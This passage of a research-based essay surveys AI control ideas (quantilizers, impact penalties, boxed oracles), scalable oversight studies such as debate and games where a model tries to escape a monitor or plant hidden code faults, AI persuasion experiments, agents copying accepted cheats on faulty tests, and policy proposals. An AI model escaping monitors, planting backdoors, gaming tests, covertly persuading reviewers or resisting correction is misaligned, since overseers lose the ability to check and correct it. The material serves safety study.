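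A quantilizer with q = 0.1 picks from the top 10 percent. This makes each action in that group ten times as likely as it was among ordinary actions and rules out nearly all the rest. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, so the expected harm is at most 1/q times as great. If one ordinary action in a million would cause a disaster, the risk with q = 0.01 is at most one in 10,000, even if every disastrous action has a very high score.

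How much performance this quantilizer loses depends on how rare the good actions are. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, an ordinary action averages 50 and the quantilizer averages 99.5, so it loses almost nothing. But suppose there is also a brilliant plan that a person would hit on once in a billion tries. The quantilizer chooses it at most once in ten million. To choose it reliably, q would have to be about one in a billion, and the limit on the risk of disaster would then be 1,000, which rules nothing out because a probability can't exceed 1. The guarantee is strong only while the system stays fairly close to what people already do, but people want a superintelligence for plans they would never think of.

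The guarantee also weakens over many decisions. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 chooses 20 steps one at a time, a particular sequence can become 10²⁰ times as likely as it would be if a person chose the steps. Taylor showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tried the method on three simple games in which the score was a poor measure of what the designer wanted. In one, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and a program trained to maximise its points leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers beat the maximisers in all three games. But they did substantially better than plain imitation of human players only in the hopping game, at q = 0.01, and somewhat worse in the other two. Carey also proved that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the score can understate an action's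 real value.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trusted collection of actions would come from. A similar question applies to language models, which developers already penalise during training for drifting too far from an earlier version. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) explains that this penalty keeps very bad outcomes unlikely if they were unlikely in the earlier version. But if the earlier version is only a learned imitation of people, a model that stays close to it may still behave differently from people. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that the penalty can also fail if the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount, because a model can then earn a very high average reward from a few extreme outputs while drifting very little and becoming no more useful.

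### Penalties for changing the world

Instead of restricting which actions a system considers, designers could penalise its effects on everything outside its task. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the system the score

U = u − μR

where u rewards the task, R measures the system's impact on the world, and μ sets how much impact matters. To measure impact, they suggest comparing the world with the system on to the world with it off, using billions of unrelated facts such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. The hope is that no system could take over the world without disturbing some of them.

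Designers would have to find the right μ. They could start with a value so high that the system does nothing and lower it gradually, but Armstrong and Levinstein warn that a single step might take the system from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. There might not be a safe setting in between, because news that the system had done anything at all could change economic policy or the future of AI.

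A low-impact system would also not deflect an asteroid heading for Earth. Armstrong and Levinstein propose getting around this with two systems that each calculate one coordinate for aiming a laser. Each calculates as if the other were off, so it predicts that the laser will miss and that its own answer will change nothing. The method fails if either system can detect that the other is running.

Naiff and Goel (2023) explain in *Low-impact agency* that even the baseline for measuring a system's impact is hard to define. If designers compare the world with how it was when the system started, the system has a reason to stop other people from changing things. If they compare it with a world in which the system never acted, the system has a reason to undo its past work, whatever harm that causes. If they compare it with what would happen if the system stopped acting now, a driverless car in the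 middle of a bend would treat a crash as the baseline.

Attainable utility preservation, a method that Turner and others developed, measures impact by how much an action changes the system's ability to pursue a range of other goals:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, a₀)|

Here Qᵢ is how well the system could do at goal i after taking an action in state s, a is the action it is considering, and a₀ is doing nothing. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages the power-seeking that instrumental convergence predicts. But it covers only the system's own abilities, and Naiff and Goel report that a system can avoid the penalty by building a second machine to hold the power.

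*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous* (2025) argues that such measures work only in fairly simple settings, such as grid worlds, because they require the system to observe the whole state of its environment. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt the idea to language-model agents by replacing the Q values with scores from overseers, which can be smaller models. Their method also automatically raises the weight of the penalty after each harmful result and lowers it after safe ones. In tests on coding tasks and text-based games, harmful results occurred at close to the rate they had chosen. This improves on guessing μ, but the method learns from harm that has already happened, so it can't be relied on to prevent a fatal first mistake.

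### Systems that only answer questions

An oracle, whose only goal is to answer questions correctly, seems to need no measure of impact. Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom analysed this design in a paper, and its shorter companion, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, argues that a safe oracle is easier to specify than a safe agent. Communists, libertarians and religious groups would want an agent to have very different values, but they would all agree that a safe oracle stays in its box and answers accurately.

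The paper argues that an oracle can be unsafe even in a box, since its answers can manipulate the people who read them. Yudkowsky played a boxed AI in five role-plays and persuaded the other player to let him out in three. The paper therefore suggests limiting the oracle to answers such as "yes", "no" and "undetermined", and resetting it after each run to hinder long-term plans. People could also put the same question to several different oracles that can't communicate, so that a lie would work only if they all told the same one.

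Another precaution is to check a random sample of the oracle's answers. If 1 percent of its answers were false, the chance of a thousand checks finding none of them would be 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. But if the oracle told one disastrous lie in a million answers, a thousand checks would miss it 99.9 percent of the time. The checks also work only on questions that people could eventually answer themselves. The Scientist AI proposal is meant to remove the motive to lie, which would help with questions that nobody can check.

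### How developers set goals in practice

Most of these designs assume that the system has a scoring rule its designers can edit. A language model may have been trained with one, but the finished model doesn't use it. Developers write a description of how they want the model to behave, then use examples and rewards to train a character that fits it. Anthropic calls its description for the Claude models a constitution.

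OpenAI's Model Spec sets fixed boundaries that no user can override, and a chain of command in which OpenAI's rules outrank a developer's instructions and a developer's outrank a user's. Within those limits, OpenAI wants models to consider the intent behind a request as well as its literal wording. OpenAI trains models to reason about written safety specifications before they answer, a method called deliberative alignment.

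Looking for the intent behind a request is somewhat like the off-switch game, in which people's choices are evidence of what they want rather than a complete definition of it. Developers can also describe corrigibility in such a document, and ordinary language has an advantage here. Soares and colleagues worried that nobody could define "shut down" precisely enough for a system halfway through constructing a building, but a language model can work out that it should leave the site safe.

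The disadvantage is that no theorem connects the document to what the model does. A designer who gives a system Armstrong and Levinstein's formula knows what it is maximising, while a developer who trains a model on a specification has to infer from its behaviour what the model learned. The evidence is mixed. In Kouremetis's tests, a strict written warning prevented most of the cheating but not all of it, and Betley and colleagues changed GPT-4o's character for the worse by training it on insecure code. Trained character can cover far more situations than a formula, but it may be easier to change by accident.

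### Would any of these methods survive a large rise in capability?

Nobody has shown that any of these limits would work on a superintelligence. The proofs concern idealised agents, the experiments mostly use small games, and the models that developers train on written specifications are not superintelligent.

Good behaviour by today's systems may also be poor evidence of how later ones will behave. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves, within its model, that a sufficiently capable agent will cause a catastrophe by maximising an imperfect score, unless the designers put an astronomical amount of information into specifying that score. An agent of limited capability maximising the same score can do better than people do now, so a flawed goal could appear to work for years. The theorem covers agents that maximise a score and may not apply to quantilizers or to language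 models with a trained character, but it does mean that a good record with weaker systems is not enough to show that stronger ones will be safe.

A very capable system might also redesign itself or build successors, which could remove several of these limits. According to *Embedded Agency*, a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successor a quantilizer. MIRI's summary is slightly more optimistic, because a quantilizer might reject handing control to a maximiser as too bizarre. Armstrong and Levinstein worry that a system that calculates its own impact penalty could change how it does so.

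Corrigibility would be especially valuable here, because the makers of a system that stayed corrigible could correct it after each increase in capability and would not need to get its goal right from the start. But Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, calls it an open research question whether anyone can achieve corrigibility in a system capable enough to resist correction. Even if a system accepted every correction, its safety would still depend on its makers noticing what needed correcting.

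## Can weaker overseers supervise a stronger system?

A superintelligence would be better than its makers at nearly everything they had to check. Their best hope of noticing its mistakes is that checking work is often easier than doing it. Someone who needs an hour to solve a sudoku can check a finished one in a couple of minutes. If the work people want from a superintelligence is also much easier to check than to do, they could supervise it even though they could never match its abilities. Researchers call methods for doing this scalable oversight.

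Computer scientists have a precise version of the idea in the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that for some problems a computer can check an answer quickly but can't find one quickly. Most of them believe it, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of a related conjecture from 1979, VP ≠ VNP. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) explains that it concerns two formulas for combining the numbers in a square table, the determinant and the permanent, which differ only in their plus and minus signs. The determinant is quick to compute, but no similarly short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent of a large table. The result doesn't settle P ≠ NP, because ordinary computers can take shortcuts that this kind of arithmetic doesn't allow.

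### Proofs that a computer can check

Anthropic released its proof as a paper and in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step of a mathematical argument, so a machine-checked version was available before any mathematician had worked through the proof.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much difference this can make. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in June 1993, and two months into the checking a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* describes how dozens of Claude agents wrote a simplified version of the repaired proof in Lean in 11 days in 2026. The Lean proof is 13 million lines long, far more than anyone could check by hand.

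An overseer who understood the statement of the theorem and trusted Lean didn't need to trust the agents or read the rest of the proof, because Lean accepts a step only if it follows from what came before. Early on, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. About 7 percent of the substantive lines in the finished proof come from those failed attempts, but they do no harm because Lean checked them too. According to Anthropic, people wrote none of the mathematics and only one line of the Lean code, the statement of the theorem. Another program confirmed that this line matched the statement in the library mathematicians normally use.

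Proof-checking software can have flaws. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one outside Lean's core, which Lean's developers fixed within days. Even so, proof checking is about as good as oversight gets. By September 2026 it was becoming routine, and according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026), the Fermat proof "hardly caused a stir".

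Most work has no such checker because nobody can state exactly what counts as success. A mathematician can state exactly the claim that no positive whole numbers satisfy an equation, but nobody can do the same for the claim that a plan will reduce poverty without doing anything we would regret. Even when the goal is exact, the answer may depend on facts that no software can derive from the text it is given. For example, somebody has to run a trial to find out whether a drug damages the liver.

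Tests can only partly verify a computer program. Developers can run them in seconds, but they cover only the cases somebody thought of, and a program can pass them all without doing what its user wanted. Finding a hidden flaw can also take more skill than creating it. For work like this, an overseer needs help judging what it can't easily verify.

### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using a second AI to help the overseer. Two systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge picks the winner. If one system defends its answer with a thousand-step argument, the judge can't check every step, but the opponent can point to the step it thinks is wrong, and the judge has to assess only that one. The researchers hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie, so honest arguments would tend to win.

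They proved that in an idealised setting, a judge who watches perfect debaters can settle a much larger class of problems than a judge who can only check a single proof. Their result assumes that the honest debater can always find the flaw in a false argument, but Beth Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that this can fail. Some false arguments are so long and tangled that an honest debater can know the conclusion is wrong without being able to locate the error.

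In experiments with language models, debate has worked better when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues tested judges on questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Language model judges answered 76 percent of the questions correctly after a debate, compared with 48 percent without one. Human judges improved from 60 to 88 percent. Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped in such tasks but gave mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters and was only less able.

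That second case is more worrying, because a debater can quote a missing passage to a judge who hasn't read the story, but can't so easily give a judge the ability to follow an argument. A superintelligence's overseers would often lack both the information and the ability.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

People could also supervise a strong system by training it on their own imperfect judgements and hoping that it learned what they meant without copying their mistakes. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested a version of this in 2023, using a small model in place of the human. They called the effect they were looking for weak-to-strong generalisation.

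They first trained the small model on a task and had it label new examples, some of them wrongly. Then they trained a larger model on those labels. To measure the result, they compared it with the small model's own accuracy and with what the larger model achieved when trained on correct labels:

share of gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling. Recovering none of the gap would mean the student had only learned to copy its teacher.

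The students usually did better than their teachers. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model came close to GPT-3.5 on a range of language tasks when the training also favored GPT-4's own confident answers over the teacher's. This probably worked because GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so the labels only had to indicate which one to do. The method worked much less well for predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, a task closer to what developers need.

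In 2024, Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan helped to explain these results by proving bounds which imply that a student can outdo its teacher when it can't reproduce the teacher's mistakes without making further errors of its own. Systematic mistakes are easier to reproduce than random ones, and a superintelligence that understood people well could learn to predict exactly where its supervisors go wrong. It would then score best in training by giving the answers they would mistakenly approve. Burns and colleagues raised a similar concern about their own experiments, since small models' errors may be harder to imitate than human ones.

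### Measuring the overseer against the overseen

None of these results shows how quickly oversight gets worse as the gap in ability widens. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure this by treating oversight as a game with a winner and a loser. They call the overseer the Guard and the system trying to defeat it the Houdini.

Every model played both roles against all the others and received a separate Elo rating for each role. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, as measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer.

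They expected the graph of skill against general ability to have two plateaus. If g is a model's general rating, its rating in the game is

- constant while g is below some threshold g₁
- rising in a straight line, by α points for each point of g, between g₁ and a second threshold g₂
- constant again once g is above g₂

A player on the lower plateau is too weak to play the game at all, while a player on the upper plateau has nothing left to learn, like someone who already plays noughts and crosses perfectly.

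They checked this on a simple counting game. Two players take turns counting upwards, each saying one to four numbers, and whoever says "21" wins. A player who stops on 1, 6, 11 and 16 can't lose, because the next target is within reach whatever the opponent adds. Models wrote programs to play the game. The programs from the weakest models were about equally bad, those from the middle group improved with the model's general ability, and those from the strongest played the winning strategy, so further ability didn't improve them.

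The upper plateau is important to the argument that a superintelligence would always outwit its makers. If people could turn oversight into a task where performance plateaus at a modest level of capability, a modestly capable overseer could reach that plateau, and a far more intelligent opponent would gain nothing from its extra intelligence. Checking a Lean proof is arguably such a task.

### The four games

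Engels and colleagues then tried four games that are closer to real oversight. In Mafia, five villagers are the Guards and must work out through discussion which player is secretly working against them. In Debate, the judge is the Guard and both debaters are Houdinis. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini plants a hidden fault in a program and the Guard has to flag it. In Wargames, an AI at an invented company tries to escape over five simulated months while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates events and decides whether the AI escaped.

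Extra ability helped the two sides to different degrees. On the main set of questions in Debate, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which makes sense because each debater faces an equally capable opponent. The pattern in Wargames was similar. In Mafia both sides improved, but the villagers improved faster. The Houdini gained more only in Backdoor Code, because stronger models were better at producing a fault that worked at all. Their working faults were no harder to detect.

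From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points stronger than the Guard in general ability.

| Game | Side that gains more from extra ability | Estimated success of oversight at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Overseen | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Overseer | 9.4% |

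Debate has by far the highest success rate mostly because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time. At this gap, the judge's skill adds less than two percentage points. In the other three games, a player who acted at random would almost never win, so the Guards' skill did help, though not nearly enough. For comparison, Engels and colleagues cite an American limit on nuclear reactors of one damaged core in 10,000 years of operation.

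The overseer did poorly despite trends in its favour, because those trends show how performance improves, not how good it was to begin with. In Wargames, the strongest Houdinis were hardly better than the weakest, so the low success rate there mostly reflects how badly weak Guards played.

The researchers estimated these percentages for a 400-point gap by extending lines fitted to their results beyond the data. The models listed in their shorter online summary, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had general ratings from 1103 to 1377, a spread of only 274 points. The estimates also assume that neither side reaches its upper plateau. If the Houdini did, the estimates would be too pessimistic.

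### Chains of supervisors

People might be able to oversee a system far beyond their own ability by working in small steps. They would use a model they trust to supervise a slightly stronger one, then trust that one to supervise the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. The percentages in the table already assume the best number of steps for each game.

The difficulty is that every step has to succeed, since a system that slips past its supervisor then supervises all the later ones. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole chain holds is the product of the chances for each. With four steps that each succeed 90 percent of the time, it is

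0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66

so a 10 percent risk at each step becomes a 34 percent risk overall.

Smaller steps are individually safer, but more of them have to hold, so the designer has to balance the two effects. Suppose both sides in a game gain one point of skill for each point of general ability, and the Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini. If the Houdini is 400 points more able, the two are level in a single step, and the Guard wins half the time. With two steps of 200 points, the Guard keeps a 200-point advantage in each and wins each with a probability of 0.76, so the chain holds 58 percent of the time. That figure falls to 52 percent with four steps and 31 percent with ten. Here two steps are best, but only a little better than one.

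More steps help in games that favour the Guard more strongly, where they can extend its advantage over a wider gap in ability. But Engels and colleagues found that adding steps appears only to make things worse if the Houdini has the advantage even when the two sides are equally able.

Several supervisors that all watch the same system are much more reliable than a chain. If three monitors each miss 10 percent of bad actions, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same action only once in a thousand times (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). But independence is hard to achieve. Three copies of one model will tend to miss the same things, and so may models from different companies that learned from much the same text. The steps of a chain might not be independent either, since an early mistake could make later ones more or less likely.

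Oversight also has to keep working. If each round carries a 1 percent risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still being in control falls below half after 69 rounds. That would take 69 years at one round a year, but less than six years at one a month. Engels and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers consider how often people take the risk as well as how large it is.

### What role-played games leave out

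The Houdinis in these games tried to defeat oversight because they were prompted to. They had not been trained to do so and had nothing at stake. A system that had developed such a goal itself might be much better at it, or might never try. Engels and colleagues would have preferred to train models to behave adversarially over time, but many of the models belong to companies that don't allow outsiders to retrain them.

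Wargames is the least realistic game. The Houdini describes an escape to a narrator instead of carrying one out, so the result depends on what the narrator judges plausible. The narrator also repeated details across games, putting the same invented scientist, Dr. Anya Sharma, in 12 percent of the transcripts. When stronger Houdinis don't win more often in a game like this, the reason could be that escaping is hard or that the narrator doesn't reward better plans.

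Other simplifications make oversight look easier than it would be. The faults in Backdoor Code were often obvious to a human reader, and each was in a short program, whereas real software spans many files. The debaters always opposed each other, although advanced systems might gain more by misleading the judge together. The models also dated from early 2025 or earlier, and today's agents are far more capable.

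The estimates are best read as evidence that it is possible to measure how oversight weakens as the capability gap grows, not as forecasts for a superintelligence. Their most useful lesson is that the result depends heavily on the game, which developers have some freedom to choose.

### The human reader as a weak point

The system under review can influence a human judge, a problem that these games between models can't capture. AI is now better at persuasion than the people who do it professionally.

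In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), either an AI or a human tried to change people's minds about a British policy question in a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win cash prizes. The AI still moved opinions by 4.6 points more on a 100-point scale. After two days of practice against the AI that had beaten them, the debaters remained 4.1 points behind. In a separate test, professional fundraisers increased average donations to a charity by about 7 pence out of a possible £1, while the AI increased them by about 21 pence.

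The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took a minute and a half over each, while the AI produced 294 words almost at once. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did only as well as the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, and inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones. Listeners' sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was false.

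This is a problem for any scheme that relies on a person reading an AI's case for its own proposal. It also suggests that overseers could partly address the problem by limiting how much a system writes and how fast. But the slower AI was still as persuasive as a trained champion, and a reviewer who sees only short answers has less to check.

The effects had mostly faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, with the AI's falling from 12.9 points to 1.9. But an effect that lasts only a few minutes may be enough to make someone wrongly approve a system's plan.

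A field experiment is more reassuring, at least at first sight. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use in daily life. For some of them, it quietly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, support for the policy had moved by about one percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly tried to persuade people moved it by 21 points.

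The covert version had few opportunities to make its argument because most users didn't bring up economics. Even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about the subject, 40 percent of the people in that group never encountered the argument. Overseers differ from these users because their job is to read what the system writes about the matter in question.

Another part of the same study is closer to their situation. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which was instructed to present social media favourably to some of them. Attitudes moved by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times the effect of the eight-week campaign, and more than half of the change remained three weeks later. So an undisclosed slant can be quite persuasive once people have a reason to discuss the topic.

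Neither study used trained reviewers, and opinions on public policy are easier to change than judgements that people can test against evidence. The participants also heard only one side. In a debate, an equally persuasive system would argue the other side, which might cancel the first system's advantage, though a judge listening to two fluent systems might not know which to believe.

### AI overseers and the agents they watch

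People can't read everything that thousands of fast agents produce, so developers already use other AI systems for much of the checking. An AI reviewer doesn't get tired and can read millions of lines, but it has its own weaknesses, as the flaws in superhuman Go programs suggest. Training a system against its monitor can also teach the system merely to appear well behaved, as when Google accidentally penalized a model's written reasoning.

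Vaid's experiments on cheating among agents suggest that good detection may not be enough either. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one test was faulty and could be passed only with a forbidden trick. An AI reviewer wrongly approved only 1 of 172 cheats, a far better record than overseers had in the games above, but its rejections failed to deter about a third of the agents.

When a check misses a cheat, agents that see the approval become more likely to cheat. A single accepted cheat in the shared record raised the rate of cheating from 44 to 96 percent in one model and from 9 to 86 percent in another. The agents often gave the earlier acceptance as their reason. Adding a note that an audit had later reversed the decision lowered copying from 96 to 68 percent, so the correction undid only part of the harm. Because one wrong approval can change how every agent that sees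 it behaves, an overseer's errors are not independent and don't average out, as the simple calculations for chains and groups of monitors assume they do.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. Cheating didn't take over completely, and when the same agents moved on to a second problem, all of them followed the rule.

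Warnings from honest agents reduced cheating. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. Only 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, and only 2 did after a second warning. Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted the cheat. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat, so AI agents don't inevitably have this weakness. But Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the results don't show how often such cheating would start in ordinary work.

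The experiments measured only the workers, so it is also unclear whether the reviewers could pick up bad habits from what they read. Oversight also depends on how much the reviewers see, as well as how well they judge it. In October 2026 the evaluation group METR reported gaps in the system that OpenAI had been using to monitor its own AI agents.

Many specialists share these doubts. In May 2026 more than 100 people from AI companies, universities, government institutes and civil society, representing 13 countries, met in Singapore to agree on priorities for safety research. In their assessment, they recommend developing debate and other forms of scalable oversight, but warn that some of these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. They also call it a central gap in the research that nobody has verified that the AI systems doing the overseeing are themselves aligned with what people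 want. This matters more as developers automate their own safety work, because their staff may no longer understand how the oversight works.

The same assessment says that better oversight does not automatically improve safety. A company that can supervise a stronger system can also use it to build an even stronger one, and may end up with systems that no person can reliably monitor. The participants concluded that human involvement remains essential.

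## What do the rival answers imply for how AI is built and governed?

People who disagree about whether a superintelligence would outwit its makers also want different policies. They disagree mostly about how AI will behave, and much less about what matters. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down arguments that guests made on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found that the two sides of the existential risk debate differed mainly in their forecasts and in their beliefs about what causes what. The AI researcher Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Evidence can inform both questions and the policies that depend on them.

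### Don't build it until somebody can control it

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can do it "safely and controllably". More than 133,000 people have signed it, according to Rost. The signatories include five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that in the organisers' own polling, 64 percent agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo.

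A ban with these conditions is based on the assumptions that nobody has yet shown how to control a superintelligence and that a failed attempt could be irreversible. It leaves open whether control is possible.

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic, and their book's website includes *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. The draft defines a superintelligence as any AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban building one and, since nobody knows how much more progress that would take, would also ban work that brings it closer.

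*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) explains how a coalition led by the United States and China could enforce such a ban. Inspectors would count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, and those between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so nobody could train another model on that scale, though people could keep using existing ones. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft also lists a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of a finished model. Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

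A treaty like this has to constrain human developers and their chips rather than a superintelligence, so it could work even if no box could hold one. But it has to start early. Scher and colleagues warn that once a model can do much of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them. AI already writes most of the code at the leading companies, so a treaty signed now might need these more invasive controls from the start.

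The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that no such regime would hold. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is very hard to get, while the main techniques for building AI are well known. They expect a ban to need ever stricter rules and worry that one breakthrough in cheap training could defeat it, leaving society with no other defences.

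Scher and colleagues accept part of this. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and its developers would no longer need approval. The agreement would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "normally a bad idea", but think these could work because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

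The case for a ban would be much weaker if developers showed that their methods of control kept working on systems far more capable than the overseers. The ban would become unenforceable if somebody trained a dangerous system on a few ordinary computers. A ban also depends on governments doubting that they could control a superintelligence. A government that accepts what Amadori and colleagues call the dominance doctrine expects to keep control, so it has a reason to build a superintelligence first.

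### Build powerful tools, but not general agents

Aguirre (2025), a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, agrees in *Keep the Future Human* that nobody could control a superintelligence, but wants people to keep building very capable AI. He thinks the worst risks come from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A system that lacks one of the three is easier to manage. A driverless car is autonomous but not general, a modest personal assistant is autonomous and general but not highly intelligent, and an adviser can be general and highly intelligent without being autonomous.

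This policy depends on a system being able to be superhuman without pursuing goals of its own in the wider world, which is also the premise behind Drexler's services and Bengio's Scientist AI. It also requires regulators to be able to tell how autonomous a system is.

Aguirre would enforce it partly by capping the total computing that goes into any AI output at 10²⁷ operations, and its speed at 10²⁰ operations per second. The speed cap partly answers Vinge's thought experiment about the fast-thinking prisoner. The cap on the total is a thousand times higher than the one Scher and colleagues want for training. Aguirre intends it to prevent runaway superintelligence, but admits that it probably wouldn't stop less extreme general agents from doing serious harm.

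He relies on liability for those agents. If a system combined all three properties, its developers would have to pay for any harm it did, even if nobody could prove they had been careless. In some cases they could also face criminal charges. Developers of systems that lacked one of the properties would face only the usual rules, under which a victim has to prove fault.

The chips could help with enforcement. A regulator could license a chip to do a fixed amount of work, then stop it by withholding the next licence. A chip's response time could also show roughly where it is. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that answers a signal within a millisecond can't be more than 150 kilometres away. Even a superintelligence couldn't make the signal travel faster than light, but it might steal the secret key that the chip uses to identify itself.

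But customers want general agents, as Gwern predicted, and companies already sell them. Aguirre answers that these products are profitable partly because the public bears the risk, and that strict liability would shift that risk to the companies. Liability should work for ordinary accidents. It is less convincing for a catastrophe, because no company could pay for the damage and there might be no court left to hear the case. Aguirre also wants judges to be able to halt dangerous projects in advance, but they would need good evidence of danger before any harm had happened.

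The policy would lose its basis if researchers found that passive, general models used their answers to pursue long-term aims. The experiments in which narrow training made models broadly hostile suggest that developers can't assume a system is safe just because its job is limited, though they don't show that passive models pursue such aims. Algorithmic progress also threatens the policy. Aguirre cites a finding that the computation needed for the same performance in image recognition has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year, and accepts that regulators might eventually have to judge systems by their abilities rather than by the computation they use.

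### Limit what AI can reach

Luuk objects that limiting a system's intelligence leaves other dangers in place, since a system with enough access can do great damage by following existing instructions. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want to limit power instead of capability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable, but deny that it must therefore become more powerful. Many people who worry about superintelligence assume that a capable enough system will gain power, so they try to make sure it has good goals, while Narayanan and Kapoor would rather stop it from gaining power.

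Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. A system should have only the access it needs for its task, its actions should be reversible where possible, and circuit breakers should stop it automatically if something goes wrong. They don't want a person to approve every decision, because that person would either start approving everything without looking or make the company too slow to compete.

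Luuk similarly recommends that AI systems only give advice by default, and that governments require audits of every action a system could take on important infrastructure. The separate approvals that Luuk wants for critical actions would also stop a system that had manipulated only one employee.

This policy depends on barriers that can stop plans nobody foresaw. Narayanan and Kapoor also believe AI won't be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. They predict it won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading others to act against their own interests.

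The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues partly test the second prediction. AI raised three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that small donations are weak evidence, because people often give willingly. But they had also written that human slowness doesn't matter for most tasks, whereas the AI's advantage in persuasion seemed to come largely from writing more and faster.

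The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues that these controls are valuable while AI is near human level but won't be enough later. It cites a computer security joke that a good password will stop ordinary criminals but not Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Spy agencies have excellent security but still have to worry that their own employees might be working for the enemy. By the same reasoning, the makers of a superintelligence would need to know that it wasn't trying to defeat them.

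Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, which the AI Futures Project was answering, does consider systems that deceive their makers. It argues that defenders have advantages too. They can look inside the system, use other AI to detect deception, and layer several defences. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to test a system in minor roles before trusting it with major ones, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone asked for them quickly would never get a more important job. This screens out a system that misunderstands its instructions, but not one that behaves well until it has enough power. They consider deception an engineering problem that developers can handle through testing and monitoring.

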